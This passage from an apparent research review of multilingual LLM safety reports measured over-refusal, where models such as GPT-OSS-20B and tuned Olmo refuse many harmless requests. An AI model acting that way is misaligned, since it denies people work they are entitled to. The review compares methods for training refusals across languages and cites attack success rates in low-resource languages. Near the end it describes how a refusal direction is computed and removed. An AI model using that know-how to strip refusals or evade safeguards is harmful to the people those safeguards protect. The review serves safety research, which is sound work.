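In Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, the ranking won 62% to 68% of comparisons with a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, after correction for length. Ordinary DPO won 51% to 65%. The results in the two lower-resource languages were much more mixed:

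| Model | Swahili, DPO | Swahili, ranking | Bengali, DPO | Bengali, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.6% | 44.1% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 50.8% | 24.6% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 53.9% |

A score of 50% means no improvement over fine-tuning. Ordinary DPO scored below 50% in every case, so it made the models worse in the languages that most needed help. The ranking prevented most of the damage in Mistral 7B, but it clearly improved only Llama 3. Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to models that know too little of the language for preference training to be stable. Giving all six pairs the same weight made the results noticeably worse and produced more answers in English, so the order of the four answers matters as well as the extra comparisons.

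### A teacher that also sees the request in English

Self-distillation gives the model a target for every token, whereas preference pairs compare whole answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to transfer refusals of harmful requests to weaker languages, in a method called Multilingual Self-Distillation. One copy of the model, the student, gets a harmful request only in the weaker language. A frozen copy, the teacher, gets the same request with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the weaker language. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so the student learns to respond as if it had been given the English version too.

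Unlike refusal training on prepared data, the method needs translated requests but no example refusals. It compares the teacher and student copies of the model on text that one of them writes. The teacher writes this text in the off-policy version. In the on-policy version the student writes it, so training covers the mistakes that the student makes.

At each token, both copies compute probabilities for what comes next, given the text so far. The objective is to minimise

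$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\tilde{w}_t \sum_{v} p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at position $t$. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests and responses.

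The weight $\tilde{w}_t$ concentrates training on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees:

$$w_t = \left(1-\frac{H_t}{\log 32}\right)\bigl(1-p_S(y_t^*)\bigr), \qquad \tilde{w}_t = n\,\frac{w_t}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities over its 32 most probable tokens. It is zero if one token has all the probability and $\log 32$ if all 32 are equally likely, so the first factor measures the teacher's confidence. $y_t^*$ is the teacher's most probable token, and the second factor is high when the student gives that token a low probability.

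In a two-token response, the first token might be the Swahili for "I cannot". If the teacher predicts it with a confidence of 0.9 and the student gives it a probability of 0.2, its raw weight is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The second token might be an ordinary connecting word. If the teacher's confidence is 0.3 and the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.9, the raw weight is $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$. The weights sum to 0.75, so the normalised weights are $2 \times 0.72 / 0.75 = 1.92$ for the first token and $2 \times 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.08$ for the second. A disagreement about the refusal therefore counts 24 times as much as an equally large one about the connecting word.

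The contrast is smaller in real responses. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the parts that bore on safety, and the average raw weight there was only 1.6 to 1.7 times the weight elsewhere. The weighting still helped a little, lowering the on-policy failure rate on Llama 3 8B from 3.3% to 2.0%. The untuned model's rate was 21.2%, so most of the improvement came from the teacher's extra context.

### Results by language

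Qin and colleagues trained on harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested ten languages with 315 requests each. They count unusable responses as failures along with harmful ones, so these figures are not attack success rates. The table gives the results of the on-policy version:

| Language | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
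| English | 2.5% | 0.6% | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 10.8% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Italian | 22.5% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| Vietnamese | 13.7% | 1.6% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| Arabic | 11.4% | 1.3% | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Korean | 17.5% | 1.3% | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| Thai | 10.8% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Bengali | 14.0% | 2.2% | 22.2% | 3.8% |
| Swahili | 69.5% | 4.1% | 94.9% | 67.6% |
| Javanese | 39.4% | 5.1% | 19.7% | 16.8% |

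Llama 3's results in Swahili and Javanese improved greatly, although neither language was in the training data. Self-distillation averaged 2.0% across the ten languages, compared with 6.1% for the best of the eleven other methods that Qin and colleagues tried on this model. Supervised fine-tuning on responses written by GPT-4o averaged 8.5% but cut Llama 3's score on a multilingual exam from 48% to 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Self-distillation left the exam score unchanged.

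In Swahili, however, Qwen3-8B failed on most requests whichever method was used. The untuned model failed on 95%, and most of the other methods did no better, though the two strongest lowered the rate to 77% and 72%. Self-distillation lowered it to 68%, and its off-policy version to 64%. Qin and colleagues attribute these high rates to the model hardly being able to write Swahili. In the off-policy version, unusable responses made up 57 of the 64 percentage points and harmful ones only 7.

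They don't give the same breakdown for the untuned model, but another experiment does. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tested it on the same set of requests, also with GPT-4o as the judge, and found 87% of its Swahili responses unusable. Combining the two gives a rough comparison:

| Qwen3-8B in Swahili | Unusable | Harmful | Safe |
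|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-distillation | about 87% | about 8% | 5% |
| After (off-policy) | 57% | 7% | 36% |

The number of harmful responses hardly changed, but the model produced far more usable responses, and the harmful share of these fell from roughly 60% to 16%. So the method improved Qwen3's behaviour in Swahili, which the 64% failure rate alone doesn't show. The model is still not dependable in Swahili, because more than half the time it can't write the language.

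An example from Qin and colleagues shows how the two problems interact. The untuned model misread a Swahili request about prostitution as a question about paying for a wedding. After training, the model recognised the harm in its English reasoning, but its Swahili answer was incoherent. Better safety training can't fix that incoherence, because the model needs more Swahili text.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that, in one set of responses from Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o labelled 139 in Javanese as unusable and only 33 as harmful. This gives some reason to doubt Qin and colleagues' claim that unusable responses are negligible outside Qwen's Swahili. Some of Llama's improvement in Javanese may therefore also come from writing more intelligibly.

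Over-refusal is the larger gap in the evidence, because Qin and colleagues publish no refusal rates for harmless requests. The trained Llama 3 failed on 2.0% of harmful requests, compared with 3.8% for its teacher. This could be a warning sign, since the student may have become stricter by learning to refuse more readily in general.

### Copying the strong language's errors and values

All these methods use one language, or judgements made in it, to guide the others. Yang and colleagues do this most strictly, always preferring the answer that began in English without checking either one. Suppose someone in Nairobi asks in Swahili what to do about a snakebite. If the English answer says to call 911 and the Swahili answer gives the Kenyan emergency number, training would favour a fluent Swahili answer with the American number. The same could happen with questions about inheritance, funerals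 or how to address an elder, where the English answer may be well written but follow the wrong customs.

Their method may also reward translationese. In every language except English, machine translations make up all of the preferred answers and none of the rejected ones. The tests would probably miss a loss of natural phrasing, because GPT-4 rather than native speakers judged the answers.

A reward model avoids the fixed rule because it can rank a good Danish answer above a bad one, whatever the English answer would have been. But it still applies preferences learned from English examples, which may include how long, direct or cheerful an answer should be. If Danes prefer something else, training on these rankings will move the model away from what they want, even if the rankings are accurate by English standards.

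Before training, Qwen3-8B failed on 14% of harmful requests in English, more than in Thai, Vietnamese or Chinese, so English isn't always the safest language. Self-distillation lowered the English failure rate to 1%, an improvement that can't come only from transferring English behaviour to other languages. The instruction to reason first seems to make the teacher safer in every language, and training makes that safer behaviour the default. Using Chinese instead of English as the teacher's language gave a slightly higher average failure rate (11.8% instead of 10.0%), although the untuned model was safer in Chinese.

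Repeated rounds can entrench errors, as they can with mined translations. The clearest evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, who let the teacher change during training. When they moved it 5% of the way towards the student at each update, Qwen3's average failure rate rose to 35%, worse than the untuned model's 22%, and its exam score fell from 65% to 58%. A 1% update did less harm but still gave a higher failure rate than a frozen teacher on this test. Yang and colleagues saw no such decline in two rounds, but two rounds are too few to rule it out.

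### When copying safe answers made models less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to transfer refusals from a different model. OpenAI's o1-mini answered about 28,000 harmful or sensitive requests in ten languages, and three smaller assistants trained on its answers. The teacher gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of the test requests, but all three students ended up with a higher attack success rate than they had started with:

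| Student | Before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama 3 was within the variation between runs, but the other two increases exceeded it. In Swahili, which was absent from the training data, Qwen3's unusable responses fell by about 10 points and its harmful responses rose correspondingly, because the model had become more fluent without learning to refuse.

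Zhang, Liu and colleagues think the main cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow new task erases some of what a model had learned, including, in this case, its safety training. They suspect that the students also magnified the teacher's occasional lapses. Another cause was the type of answer, which they tested by changing the data. An automatic classifier labelled 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, meaning safe answers that discuss the sensitive subject in some detail. A small model can learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini explained why any apparent benefits could not be separated from his crimes, while the tuned Gemma went on to list ideas of his that had appealed to Germans.

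Training on simple refusals alone lowered the attack success rate of Llama 3 and Qwen3 below where it had started, but not Gemma's. The filtering also removed the remaining 10% of answers, which included any harmful or irrelevant ones, so the borderline answers may not have been the only problem. Even with the filtering, Llama 3's accuracy in school mathematics fell from 70% to 61%, and Qwen3's from 92% to 88%. A model trained only on refusals might also refuse harmless requests more often, which these tests did not measure.

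The experiment used an external teacher, so it doesn't directly contradict the results of self-distillation. The comparison is still useful because Qin and colleagues used the same collection of training requests and two of the same models. Their student matched the probabilities of a copy of itself, while o1-mini's students imitated finished answers in another model's style. When Qin and colleagues showed the teacher a ready-made refusal, Llama 3's failure rate was 11.6% instead of 2.0%, and its exam score dropped to 19%. Both studies suggest that examples of safe text are a poor substitute for the model's own reasons to refuse.

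Before training on preference pairs, a developer can cheaply test the central assumption by having native speakers compare the supposedly better and worse answers without knowing which is which. Requests about local matters are counted separately. About 400 pairs give a margin of error of 5 points. The developer has to repeat the test with fresh answers before each new round. Once the speakers agree with the assumed ranking only about 50% of the time, the model's own answers no longer show which language to learn from.

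## Training refusals in many languages

Language models have often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages that they refuse in English. Developers can address this directly by training a model on harmful requests in those languages paired with refusals, and on similar harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Such data is scarce because native speakers willing to write harmful requests are expensive and hard to find, and language models often refuse to translate English ones.

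### Requests built from templates

Neuwinger and colleagues avoided most of those refusals with templates. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, appeared in October 2026. The harm in a request usually comes from a few words, which a template can replace with slots. In "Write a message encouraging students to join in a beach clean-up", for example, "students" can become a slot labelled GROUP and "a beach clean-up" one labelled ACTIVITY. The template itself is neither harmful nor harmless. A model should write the message if ACTIVITY is a clean-up and refuse if it is a harassment campaign.

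The pipeline starts from harmful English requests in public test sets:

1. Google's Gemma 4 31B replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled slots. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the judge for the pipeline, checks that the template makes sense on its own.
2. Gemma translates the template into the target language, leaves the slots as they are, and writes two paraphrases. If the judge finds mistakes in the translation, Gemma corrects only those passages.
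3. Gemma fills the slots of all three templates in the target language, with up to five harmful versions of each.
4. It also fills the slots with harmless words, so the harassment campaign might become a clean-up or a football match.
5. Where one fits, it uses a name or event from a list of local groups, institutions and events for that language. In a harmless Swahili request, the activity could be a harambee, a Kenyan community fundraiser.

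Gemma writes each finished request as a whole, because pasting a word into a slot would produce ungrammatical sentences in many languages. In Zulu, for instance, the prefixes of other words depend on the noun.

The matched harmless requests help prevent a model from learning to refuse requests because of their wording. If every training request that began "Write a message encouraging" were paired with a refusal, the model could learn to refuse any request containing that phrase. Neuwinger and colleagues added about 25,000 short harmless requests to the training mix for a similar reason. Without them, nearly all the short requests in the safety data would have been paired with refusals, and the model could have learned to refuse requests because they were short.

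The training collection expands 2,500 English requests into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, including English. Neuwinger and colleagues set aside 500 of the 2,500 requests, with all their variants, for testing. A separate test set expands 200 requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, into about 216,000 prompts in 60 languages, including English. Since all the prompts come from 2,700 English requests, they vary much more in wording and names than in subject. Local names fitted only about 28% of the templates. Localising a prompt also only adds local details to a kind of harm already in the English collections, so a harm particular to Swahili speakers could be missing.

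For each of 11 languages, one or two native or fluent speakers with experience in AI safety or content moderation checked a sample of the prompts. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They called 19% of the harmless labels wrong, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful, and were unsure about the rest or skipped them. Some refusals counted as over-refusals may therefore be correct. The languages were Chinese and ten European ones, so the check provides little evidence about the quality of the prompts in Swahili, Yoruba or Bengali.

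### Different gaps in different models

Neuwinger and colleagues tested several open models on the HarmBench prompts:

| Model | Attack success, English originals | Attack success, translated | Attack success, localised | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
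| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |

Testing only in English would have put Olmo among the safest of these models and Llama last, but Olmo was the worst in translation. The panel contains only open-weight models, so it doesn't show how the main commercial assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google behave in these languages.

Part of Llama's apparent advantage outside English comes from comparing different requests. The English column uses the 200 originals, while the translated column uses prompts built from templates. Llama's attack success rate on English template prompts was 8.0%, which reduces the gap between English and translated prompts from 7.7 points to 2.7.

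The average also hides very different behaviour from one language to the next. These are Llama's results on template prompts:

| Language | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% |
| Estonian | 2.5% | 19.8% |
| English | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Japanese | 14.5% | 0.7% |
| Yoruba | 16.0% | 0.3% |

Llama seems more ready to refuse any kind of request in Dutch than in Yoruba, rather than better at recognising harm in Dutch. Its low average outside English therefore isn't good evidence of safety. The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain these differences either, because Japanese has plenty. Olmo's attack success rate ranged from 2.4% in French to 24.4% in Greek and 25.8% in Albanian.

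Qwen3.5-27B shows that the gap is avoidable. Its attack success rate was at most 1.2% in any language, and it refused few harmless requests on this test. On the 500 held-out training requests, which are longer and more elaborate, its attack success rate was similar, but its over-refusal rate rose to 17.0%. GPT-OSS-20B achieved its low attack success rates largely by refusing many requests, including harmless ones. Its over-refusal rate was 31.8% on one test and 45.1% on the other.

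Neuwinger and colleagues scored every response in the HarmBench comparison, including any incoherent ones, so some of the low attack success rates may reflect weak ability in the language.

Localised prompts had lower attack success rates than translated ones for most models, but they exposed different failures. In a comparison that changed only the names, local and generic versions succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in at least one version succeeded in both. In one German example, Olmo-3-7B refused all five generic versions of a request to encourage harassment but complied with the localised one.

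### Training results and their costs

Neuwinger and colleagues weighted their training mix 73.5% toward ordinary instructions, about 16% toward answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and about 10.5% toward refusals. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning, they used DPO on the model's own answers. They ranked a refusal above a harmful answer when the request was harmful, and a helpful answer above a refusal when it was harmless.

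By then the models rarely complied with harmful requests, so few of those requests yielded a preference pair. For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs came from harmless requests, so the DPO stage mostly trained the model not to refuse them.

The table shows each assistant model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after DPO. Attack success and over-refusal are averages across the HarmBench languages, and the mathematics score is accuracy on school problems in English.

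| Model | Measure | Start | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Attack success | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| | Over-refusal | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| | Mathematics | 83.0% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Apertus-8B | Attack success | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| | Over-refusal | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| | Mathematics | 63.3% | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
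| | Over-refusal | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| | Mathematics | 84.0% | 67.9% | 68.5% |

Attack success fell sharply in all three models. Over-refusal fell in Apertus and rose only slightly in Llama. In Olmo it rose sharply, but only in languages other than English. It stayed at about 10% in English and went from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili.

If a Swahili service received 100 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that resemble them, the original Olmo would, at the measured rates, answer about 20 of the harmful requests and refuse 1 or 2 of the harmless ones. The trained Olmo would answer 1 harmful request and refuse about 225 harmless ones, or roughly 12 extra wrong refusals for each harmful answer avoided. Llama's attack success in Swahili fell from 16.8% to 2.6% with no increase in over-refusal, so the trade-off depends on the model as well as the data. A good average can also hide a worse result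 in one language, as with Apertus, whose over-refusal in Yoruba rose from zero to 27.3%.

The true increase in over-refusal is probably somewhat smaller, because the judge, another OpenAI model, also counts hedged and partial answers as refusals. When Neuwinger and colleagues counted only full refusals, most of the over-refusal that came from fine-tuning disappeared. Judges from a different company agreed only moderately with the OpenAI judge on which answers were harmful (a kappa of 0.40 to 0.46), mainly because it is stricter. Attack success still fell under these other judges in both models checked, Apertus and Llama.

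Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the loss in mathematics comes from the general instructions rather than the refusals, and some of their other runs support this. When they trained a base model of a newer Apertus version on the full mix, its mathematics score fell from 67.6% to 58.0%. When they trained it on the safety data alone, the score was 66.8%. With the older Apertus base model, however, the full mix and the safety data alone gave nearly the same result. A developer could try replacing the general instructions before dropping the safety data.

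Tests built from templates favour models trained on templates. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and Ermis (2024) provide a more independent test in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. They collected harmful requests that people wrote and labelled as global or local harms. Helping someone steal a bank PIN is harmful anywhere, while only people from a region may recognise a local insult. They report that alignment methods could address both kinds of harm across six languages with little loss of general performance.

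On the human-written prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues' models had little room to improve. Olmo's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.1% to 2.6% after fine-tuning, then fell to 0.5% after DPO. Apertus's rate rose from 0.7% to 1.1%, then fell to 0.1%. So DPO seems to be needed in addition to fine-tuning, and the large drops on template prompts may overstate the benefit for requests people write themselves. But the human-written prompts date from 2024, and developers may have trained newer models on them or similar ones.

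### Languages absent from the refusal data

Sixteen of the HarmBench languages were not in the refusal data. Attack success fell to nearly the same level in these as in the 43 trained languages other than English:

| Model | Trained languages, before and after | Unseen languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2%, 1.1% | 11.0%, 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3%, 2.8% | 15.1%, 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0%, 2.0% | 16.0%, 2.1% |

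Many of the unseen languages have a close relative in the training data. Catalan and Galician are close to Spanish, for example, and Bosnian is close to Croatian and Serbian. The only two African languages among the sixteen did worse in Apertus, where attack success fell from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu. Llama's rate in Zulu fell from 26.9% to 6.4%, which was still its highest in any language after training. Even in Amharic, which was in the training data, Olmo's attack success rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, although few of its responses there may have been clear enough to score.

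Over-refusal also spread to unseen languages. In Llama, the average rate across the sixteen rose from 4.0% to 6.8%, and the rate in Irish rose from zero to 14.8%.

These results compare each model with its own starting point. They don't include a model trained on the same refusals in English alone, so they can't show how much of the improvement required training in 44 languages.

### Preference training for safety

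Two other projects train models to prefer safe answers. *MPO* (2025), short for multilingual reward gap optimisation, takes part of its training signal from the model's own reward gap, which measures how strongly the model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. The gap tends to be wide in English and narrower in languages with less safety training. MPO trains the model to bring its gap in other languages closer to the English one, which makes the method less dependent on the uneven quality of translated answers.

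*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes RefusEU, a machine-written dataset in 12 European languages for training refusals with methods such as DPO. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed safe and kept answering in the right language, with little loss of performance. Smaller models struggled, particularly in low-resource settings.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested published versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained with each method. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. The average attack success rate across the nine other languages was 3.3% for the original model, 3.9% after MPO, 0.9% after training on MSafeTemp, and 0.0% after RefusEU. Only one of the nine, Italian, is European, so RefusEU's refusals carried over well beyond European languages. But the comparison doesn't report how often that model refuses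 harmless requests, so the 0.0% is hard to interpret.

MPO brought no improvement here, but experiments on other models found large gains. Those models had much higher starting rates, which could explain some of the difference, since a starting rate of 3.3% leaves little to improve.

### Transfer without further training

A developer can combine two existing models instead of training one on refusals in Swahili. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) trained one copy of an assistant on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in the target language and another copy on 2,000 English safety examples. They then merged the two by taking each layer from one copy or the other.

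The choice depends on where each round of training changed the model most. For layer $m$, they computed

$$d_m = \frac{n_m^{\text{safe}}}{\sum_k n_k^{\text{safe}}} - \frac{n_m^{\text{lang}}}{\sum_k n_k^{\text{lang}}}$$

Here $n_m$ is the size of the change in the layer's parameters divided by the size of the original parameters. Each fraction is the layer's share of all the change in one copy. The merged model takes the layer from the safety copy if $d_m$ is above 0.001, from the language copy if it is below −0.001, and otherwise uses the average of the two. A layer with 3.4% of the change in the safety copy and 3.0% in the language copy has $d_m = 0.004$, so it comes from the safety copy.

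The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to the MultiJail requests, according to two judges. The averages cover Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

| Version | Average, Gemma 3 as judge | Average, Qwen3Guard as judge | Swahili, Gemma 3 | Swahili, Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 46.0% | 32.6% | 55.9% | 14.7% |
| Tuned on the target language | 53.9% | 37.8% | 58.5% | 17.8% |
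| Tuned on English safety data | 24.2% | 16.0% | 33.4% | 10.3% |
| Tuned on both together | 38.7% | 26.0% | 42.6% | 12.7% |
| Merged by layer | 31.4% | 18.7% | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Tuning on ordinary instructions in the target language made the model less safe. Merging made it safer than it had been before that tuning, but the copy tuned only on English safety data was safer still. The case for merging is that it preserves what the language copy learned, and the merged models matched or beat the language copies on several general tests. Shin and Hwang's metrics don't include refusals of harmless requests, so part of the English copy's advantage could come from over-refusal.

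With Gemma as the judge, neither tuning on English safety data nor merging lowered Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate in Swahili. The rate was 72.9% originally, 75.8% after tuning and 74.3% after merging. This fits the earlier finding that the model can hardly write Swahili.

The choice of judge affects these figures more than most of the remedies do. Gemma labels almost four times as many of Llama's Swahili answers unsafe as Qwen3Guard does. With the judge Neuwinger and colleagues used, the same Llama model's attack success rate averaged only 4.3% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The experiments also differed in other settings, and the figures are too far apart to compare remedies across studies.

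In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) change a much smaller part of the model. They first looked for "safety neurons", units inside a layer whose activity differs clearly between harmful and harmless requests. High-resource languages shared many of these neurons with one another, while low-resource languages shared fewer. Amplifying the English safety neurons made models safer in several languages, but the effect varied considerably.

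Liang and colleagues therefore calculate a small change, $\Delta$, to the weights that feed the safety neurons. The aim is for a harmful request in Bengali to activate them as its English version does. The change minimises

$$\lVert X\Delta - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert X_0\Delta\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

The rows of $X$ are the layer's inputs for harmful requests in the weaker language, and $D$ is the difference between the activations they should produce and the ones they do. Minimizing the first term reduces that difference. $X_0$ contains the inputs for harmless requests, so the second term discourages changes to the layer's outputs for those requests. The third term keeps the change $\Delta$ small, and the constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance among the three terms. Linear algebra gives the best $\Delta$ directly, without a training run.

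The table shows how many of 313 translated harmful requests received unsafe answers, as judged by Qwen3Guard:

| Model and language | Original | Weight editing | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |

MPO did much better on Qwen, and weight editing did better on Llama in Bengali. Combining the two usually worked best. Editing made both Llama models slightly worse in Hebrew. Mathematics scores barely changed in most models, but when Liang and colleagues left out the protection for harmless inputs on a small Llama model, mathematics accuracy fell from 18.4% to 11.0% while safety stayed about the same. Their main results don't include over-refusal, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters.

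For a developer with a Swahili assistant, fine-tuning on 2,000 English safety examples is a small first experiment. If the attack success rate in Swahili falls without the model refusing more harmless requests or giving more unusable answers, the developer may not need anything else. If the rate doesn't fall and the model writes Swahili well, the developer can try template data in Swahili next. This data should include at least as many harmless requests as harmful ones, and the developer should follow fine-tuning with DPO on the model's own answers. Merging is most useful to a developer whose good Swahili model lost some of its refusals during tuning.

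### Harms that the tests miss

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 search results. They group safety alignment methods by whether they change the training data, the training objective or the model's internal parameters, and conclude that these methods are poorly validated in African languages. Some of the studies found that safety training mainly helps languages that are already well represented in pretraining. The review covers only publications in English, so it could have missed local work.

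Most multilingual safety tests are still translations from English. Researchers have built tests around local harms for Southeast Asia, South Asia and Kazakhstan, but Lemofouet and colleagues found only a few for African languages. One covers refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, and another, UbuntuGuard, is based on African policies.

Refusal tests can also miss dangerous answers to ordinary questions. GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no harmful answers in the template tests, but Lemofouet and colleagues cite examples by Inuwa-Dutse in which it presented toxic local products as safe for people when answering in Hausa. Someone who asks whether such a product is safe needs an accurate warning, and training a model to refuse harmful requests won't teach it which products sold in northern Nigeria are poisonous.

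## Finding out why a language still lags

Suppose a developer has tuned an assistant on Swahili instructions and refusals, and it still complies with harmful Swahili requests that it refuses in English. More examples of the same kind may not help. The failure can occur at any of four points between reading a request and answering it:

| Question | Test | Sign of failure | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
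| Does the model understand the request? | It answers Swahili requests in English | Answers that miss the point | More Swahili pretraining text |
| Can it write the language? | It answers English requests in Swahili | Repetition, invented words, broken script | More Swahili pretraining text |
| Does it represent the request as it does the English one? | The developer checks whether the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests in English also separates them in Swahili | Little or no separation at any layer | More Swahili tuning data, including translations of English examples |
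| Does that representation trigger the trained behaviour? | The developer compares the separation with the actual refusal rate | Clear separation but few refusals | Targeted training on refusals and similar harmless requests |

The order of the tests matters because an early failure can look like a later one. For example, a model that misreads a harmful request won't refuse it, even if its refusal training was good. The first two tests need only prompts, but the other two need the model's internal vectors, so only the developer can run them on a closed model. Most of the evidence behind these tests concerns refusals, although the same sequence applies to other trained behaviour.

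### Understanding and writing

A rough first measure is the "following rate", the share of responses that engage with the request, whether by refusing or complying. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 translated harmful requests. GPT-4's following rate was 98% to 100% in nine high-resource languages and 65% to 82% in nine low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu.

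The instruction-following rate depends on both understanding and writing, since a model can understand a request and still produce an incoherent answer. Asking for the answer in a different language from the request helps test the two abilities separately. Harmless requests work best because a refusal shows little about either ability.

Native speakers who read model outputs for Oppong and colleagues found both kinds of failure. When someone asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in Twi how to make an offensive joke, it replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof. Mistral answered an Amharic request for antidepressants in words that don't exist. Llama did better in Swahili. When asked for help opening a fake bank account, it replied in Swahili that it could not open bank accounts.

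A model that badly fails either test needs more text in the language, as did the Llama 2 models that wrote nonsense in Icelandic whatever the tuning mix. If a model writes well but in the wrong language, a few dozen tuning examples may be enough.

### Features that languages share

A model that can understand and write Swahili may still process a Swahili request differently from its English translation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method for following this processing step by step. The method identifies features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traces how they activate one another in a circuit.

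The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and activated a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. So the shared features affect the answer.

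Anthropic also found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) that this shared processing is centred on English. They converted each layer's vectors into words while four models wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. As Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its inner layers before the French ones. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 41% of words in Aya 23, which has the most multilingual training of the four, and for 71% in Gemma 2, which has the least. English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical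 words.

This test can't fully settle the question. It always produces a word, so even a concept that belonged to no language would probably come out as an English word in a model trained mostly on English. The second experiment is stronger evidence. Schut and colleagues steered the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding vectors to their activity. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than those computed from sentences in the language the model was writing. If the models could access the shared concepts equally well from every language, the source language should have made little difference.

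The two accounts are compatible, because a model can share concepts between languages and still connect those concepts most strongly to English. The circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed signs that English was the default output. But these experiments included no low-resource languages, so they don't show whether a request in Swahili or Twi reaches the shared features.

### One refusal direction for many languages

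Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for shared processing in refusals. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. In each language, they averaged a model's internal vectors for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

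The result, $r$, is the refusal direction. It differs from layer to layer, and they kept the version whose removal reduced refusals most. To remove it, they subtracted from every internal vector $x$ the part that lies along $r$:

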